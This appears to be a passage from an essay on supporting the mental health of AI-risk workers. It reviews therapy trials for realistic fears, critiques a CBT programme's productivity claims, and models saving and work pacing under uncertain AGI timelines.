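Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) is a form of CBT that doesn't try to reduce painful feelings directly. *Acceptance and commitment therapy as an approach for working with climate distress* (Williams and Samuel, 2024) explains how ACT could help people who face a real threat. Clients practise noticing a thought such as "it's too late" as a passing event that they don't have to obey or argue with. They also let unpleasant feelings come and go, because trying to suppress them often brings them back more strongly. Then they choose what to do based on their values. If Ben thought "nothing I do matters" while reading to his daughter, he could notice the thought and keep reading.

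The plan for a trial with cancer patients, *Acceptance and commitment therapy for adults with advanced cancer (CanACT)*, gives a reason to prefer this approach when a danger is real. Conventional treatments reduce distress by solving problems, but the problems of someone who may be dying have no simple solutions.

People can accept a likely outcome in this sense and still try to prevent it. Greenberg compares this to a patient who accepts that they will probably die within a year but still does everything possible to survive. A patient in denial might not bother with treatment, and would have to keep fighting off the thought of dying.

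Some people worry that they would work less if they felt calmer. Williams and Samuel recognise this dilemma, because people who are more distressed about climate change also tend to do more about it. Greenberg responds with a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns, in which you have a dial that controls how afraid you feel. Rodriguez, who had been inclined to think constant fear was the right response to the facts, said she would turn hers down a long way but not to zero. Her answer doesn't show whether she would work less at that level of fear.

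Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 60 people distressed about climate change to either eight weeks of therapist-supported online CBT or a waiting list. By design, the treatment did not involve questioning how serious climate change is. Afterwards, treated participants were less depressed than those on the waiting list (by 0.87 standard deviations), less stressed (0.76) and less distressed about the climate (0.79). A randomly chosen treated person would be less depressed than a randomly chosen person on the waiting list about 73% of the time.

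The trial found no significant difference in anxiety or insomnia, so the treatment may do less for someone whose main problem is fear. It also found no significant difference in environmental behaviour, but this is only slightly reassuring, because with 30 people in each group the trial could easily have missed a drop of half a standard deviation. Comparing a treatment with a waiting list can also make it look more effective than it is, since the people waiting know that they aren't getting help yet.

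*Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) reports on nine participants who agreed to be interviewed a year after treatment. Many said they felt much the same about climate change but coped with the feelings better. One realised that "even if I feel worse, it doesn't mean the climate gets better". Another had replaced "doomsday panic" with "sober concern". The interviewer had helped create the treatment and been one of the therapists, so participants may have been reluctant to criticise it.

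Therapy has also helped people with other realistic fears. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a randomised trial with 52 people in the summer of 2020, found moderate to large effects compared with a waiting list. *Acceptance and commitment therapy reduces psychological distress in patients with cancer* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) combined 16 randomised trials with 711 patients. These are the closest available comparisons with fear of AI. Therapy can therefore probably help someone without changing their mind about a danger, but these studies don't show how much it would help people who work on AI risk.

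Many worried people may not need treatment. Williams and Samuel cite a survey of 1,332 British adults in which 46% were very or extremely worried about climate change, but only 4% had moderate or severe climate anxiety, a measure that includes difficulty functioning.

### News, rest and company

The evidence that everyday habits help is weaker. Greenberg's advice about news and rest comes from experience and general psychology, and he cites no trials of it among people who work on AI risk.

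He subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and often he thinks even that one isn't worth reading. People who work on AI need to know more, so he suggests they choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. A reliable system lets them stop monitoring the news, much as a complete to-do list lets them stop keeping every task in mind. Ben could read one newsletter a week and ask a colleague to phone him about anything that can't wait.

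People often scroll through social media to rest but come away more tense. Greenberg recommends replacing scrolling with something equally restful that they will be glad to have done, such as walking the dog or calling a friend. Replacing it with work usually fails because they still need to rest.

The online essay *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* argues that rest is not the main remedy for burnout in the field, because burnout usually comes from hopelessness and many people return from weeks or months off with the same problem. It suggests asking whether you feel hopeless about most things or only about AI. Hopelessness about most things is probably a symptom of depression. Greenberg says that one of the most effective treatments for depression is scheduling activities you normally enjoy and doing them even if you expect to get nothing out of them. If only the work seems hopeless, the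 essay suggests finding a project that is more likely to succeed or that you would enjoy even if it failed.

The essay also recommends spending more time with hopeful people. This may improve someone's mood, but it could distort their forecasts, because they would be choosing which opinions to hear based on how cheerful those opinions are.

Friends who doubt the danger can still be supportive. Greenberg advises talking to them about feelings instead of forecasts. A friend can sympathise with "I think about AI all day and it upsets me" without believing that AGI will arrive by 2029. In Greenberg's survey, many people advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. An unusually large share of those who had tried therapy named it as one of the things that had helped most, and the same was true of medication and of talking to friends and family. But people often look for help when they feel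 worst, and some would have recovered anyway.

### Does group therapy add a working day to the week?

The same problem affects the most specific claim about support for people in this field. Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that serves people in effective altruism, reports that its CBT programme adds 4 to 8 productive hours to a participant's week. It says that small groups meet online for 90 minutes with a trained facilitator and practise techniques between sessions. The programme is free and takes four to five hours a week for 12 weeks.

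Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) explains the figure of 8 hours. Participants worked an average of 2.7 more hours a week than before. They also rated themselves about 19% more productive while working, which the organisation counted as another 5.2 hours. About two-thirds of the gain is therefore based on participants' own ratings of their productivity, and the developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up. The average also excludes 11 of the 59 people who started, because they dropped out or didn't complete the final survey. If those 11 gained nothing, the average falls from 7.9 hours to 6.4.

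*Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the program with 218 participants from 2023 to 2025. Average scores on a 24-point depression questionnaire started between 8.6 and 9.9, just below the common threshold of 10 for clinical concern, and fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points over 12 weeks. Productivity rose by 0.37 to 0.52 standard deviations. The improvements were similar in all three years. However, the evaluation had no control group, and at least two of the paper's seven authors have worked for Rethink Wellbeing.

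A control group matters because people tend to sign up when they feel bad. Suppose Clara's depression score averages 7 but drifts between 5 and 9. If she joins the programme when it is 9, it will probably be close to 7 three months later whether or not she attends. Without a control group, researchers would credit the programme with the fall of about two points.

In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing planned a randomised trial for 2024, but participants in the 2024 study chose their own version of the programme, according to its registration, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*. Kuhlmeier and colleagues found no reliable difference in results between the standard version and one with much less guidance, although people attended 81% of sessions in the standard version and 51% in the other. The meetings may matter less than the exercises, or people might have improved anyway.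 The groups were also too small to rule out a real difference.

The programme could still be worth trying, since it takes a participant only about 48 to 60 hours. Participants would recover that time within eight weeks if it really adds 8 hours a week, or in about six months if it adds 2 and the gain lasts. The evidence is much too weak to support Rethink Wellbeing's 2023 claim that the programme might do more good per dollar than the best global health charities. That estimate assumed that participants would gain six hours a week for a year and a half.

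A commenter on the 2023 announcement worried that promising higher productivity would add to the pressure that makes many of these people unwell. The programme manager replied that mentioning productivity attracts people, and that the sessions then help them question the belief that they must be productive to have any worth.

### Saving and pacing with an uncertain deadline

Therapy can't settle how much Ben should pay into his pension or how hard he should work. The two examples below use invented numbers to show how such decisions could depend on a timeline, and are not meant as advice.

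Suppose someone has a fixed sum to divide between spending now and spending later, and let q be the chance that neither extinction nor great wealth makes the savings pointless. Suppose also that the person has logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, and that they value later satisfaction as much as present satisfaction. They should choose the share s to save that maximises

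ln(1 − s) + q ln(s)

The best choice is the point where saving slightly more would cost as much satisfaction now as it could be expected to add later. There, 1/(1 − s) = q/s, which gives

s = q / (1 + q)

| Chance that savings will matter (q) | Share to save |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 85% | 46% |
| 70% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 9% |

When the chance that savings will be useful (q) falls from 100% to 50%, the share saved falls by only a third. A reserve is worth keeping even if it may never be needed, because having some savings is much better than having none. If Ben thought that AGI arriving by the end of 2029 would make his savings worthless, and that they would otherwise keep their value, q would be 70% and he would save 41%. If he thought he would still need money in half of those AGI futures, he would save 46%. Even Ann, who gives AGI by 2029 a 90% chance, would save 9% if she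 thought it would make her savings worthless.

The formula assumes the person will have no other income later. People who expect to keep earning can save less. Someone who expects AI to take their job without making them rich has a reason to save more, so a short timeline isn't always a reason to spend more.

For the second example, suppose a steady worker produces 1 unit of useful work a year. A sprinter produces 1.3 in the first year, burns out, and then produces 0.6 a year. If the deadline is T years away, and T is at least 1, the sprinter produces more in total when

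1.3 + 0.6(T − 1) > T

which means when T is below 1.75. With a one-year deadline the sprinter wins by 1.3 to 1, but with a five-year deadline the sprinter loses by 3.7 to 5. Someone who thought the deadline was either one year away or five would have to be more than 81% sure of the earlier date before sprinting made sense, because they would risk losing 1.3 units to gain 0.3.

The result depends heavily on how long the burnout lasts. If the sprinter recovered fully after one bad year, they would end up only 0.1 behind. Sprinting also looks better if early work is worth more, perhaps because governments will soon make decisions that are hard to reverse. If work in the first year counted double, the sprinter would win with any deadline under 2.5 years.

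People can't know in advance how much strain they can take, which is a reason to watch for early signs of trouble. Respondents to Greenberg's survey advised acting when sleep or motivation starts to slip, before it becomes impossible to work. Greenberg points out that even athletes who care only about winning an Olympic medal take days off, because constant strain would make them slower.

### The case for an ordinary life

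In these calculations, rest and savings are means to an end. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who advises people to work in the Fast World but live in the Slow World, also values ordinary life for its own sake. She likes coffee in bed on Sundays and rewatching the same television programmes, and learning that she might die young hasn't made her want a more exciting life.

Hastings-Woodhouse also thinks that feeling short of time leads to bad decisions. She builds on Greenberg's point that people who believe they have only one option may stay in an abusive relationship or the wrong job. Similarly, she thinks people who believe they have very little time may see every opportunity as one of their last, and so have sex or get drunk in ways they later regret.

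Hastings-Woodhouse sees dignity in being in the middle of normal life when disaster comes, though disaster films often make people look foolish for complaining about traffic just before the asteroid hits. She credits the idea to C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 that if an atomic bomb was going to kill everyone, they should be "doing sensible and human things" when it came, such as teaching, bathing the children or playing tennis.

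Her approach differs from acceptance because she wants to "delude" herself about the future at moments such as a friend's engagement. Greenberg thinks denying a danger makes it harder to feel stable, because the thought keeps coming back. A therapist who used ACT might encourage her to enjoy the engagement with the forecast still in mind. Without an experiment comparing the two, people can reasonably use whichever works for them. Denial is riskier, though, because it could also affect decisions about work and money.

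### Should support be special to AI risk?

People who want better support for AI safety workers disagree about whether the field needs services of its own. In an online discussion of Greenberg's survey, one commenter blamed much of the distress on ordinary working conditions. The commenter thought the belief that the work is uniquely hard to bear was flattering and could lead people to overlook dull measures that other professions have already tried. Another replied that universities have known about their mental health problems for decades without solving them, and that support should always suit the people who use it.

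Rethink Wellbeing favours tailored support and cites research suggesting that it can be up to four times as effective. But one of the two studies it cites was about adapting therapy to clients' cultures, which is different from adapting it to their jobs. Better arguments for specialists are that they are less likely to treat a client's fear of AI as irrational and that clients have to explain less to them. Staff with confidentiality agreements may also feel unable to tell an outside therapist what is troubling them, although the same would apply to a specialist outside the company.

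Support from within the field has a serious drawback when someone's colleagues, friends and support group are all the same people, because nobody is left to question what the group believes. An independent therapist can at least notice when a client has stopped seeing anyone who disagrees.

A shortage of specialists may not be the main obstacle either. One directory lists 80 therapists and coaches for people in effective altruism, but one coach recalls only about a dozen enquiries from the community, outside its conferences, in nearly five years of work.

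In their climate treatment, Lindhe and colleagues used mostly standard CBT methods, chose modules to suit each participant's symptoms, and told participants that their concern was understandable. A therapist who knew little about AI could do the same after a short briefing, so it makes sense to start with established treatments and add specialist services only if they prove better. Researchers could test whether they do by randomly assigning AI safety workers to a specialist or to an ordinary therapist who had been briefed.

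### What employers can change

Employers and funders can change working conditions that therapy can't, such as 90-hour weeks and insecure three-month fellowships. They could offer longer contracts, tell people earlier whether their funding will continue, and guarantee time off after an intense period of testing. A rota for monitoring urgent news would let everyone not on duty switch off, knowing that someone was watching. Managers could also stop praising the people who work the longest hours.

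Some employers already pay for support. 80,000 Hours covers the full cost of the CBT programme for its staff, according to Rethink Wellbeing's *Applications Open*. Organisations could also bring together people who do similar work. A commenter from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where staff from different companies discussed shared technical problems. The meetings weren't meant as emotional support, but they made the commenter feel less alone with a difficult problem.

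Employers could test many of these changes by introducing them in a few randomly chosen teams first and comparing those teams' sleep, distress and output with the other teams'. Without such tests, the main evidence for shorter hours and longer contracts in AI safety is what staff say is wearing them out.

An employer's interests can also differ from those of its staff. In the pacing example, the sprinter loses if the deadline is more than 1.75 years away, but a company could get 1.3 units every year by replacing each exhausted sprinter with a fresh one. Staff are harder to replace in AI safety, where experienced people are scarce, so employers there have more reason to protect the people they have.
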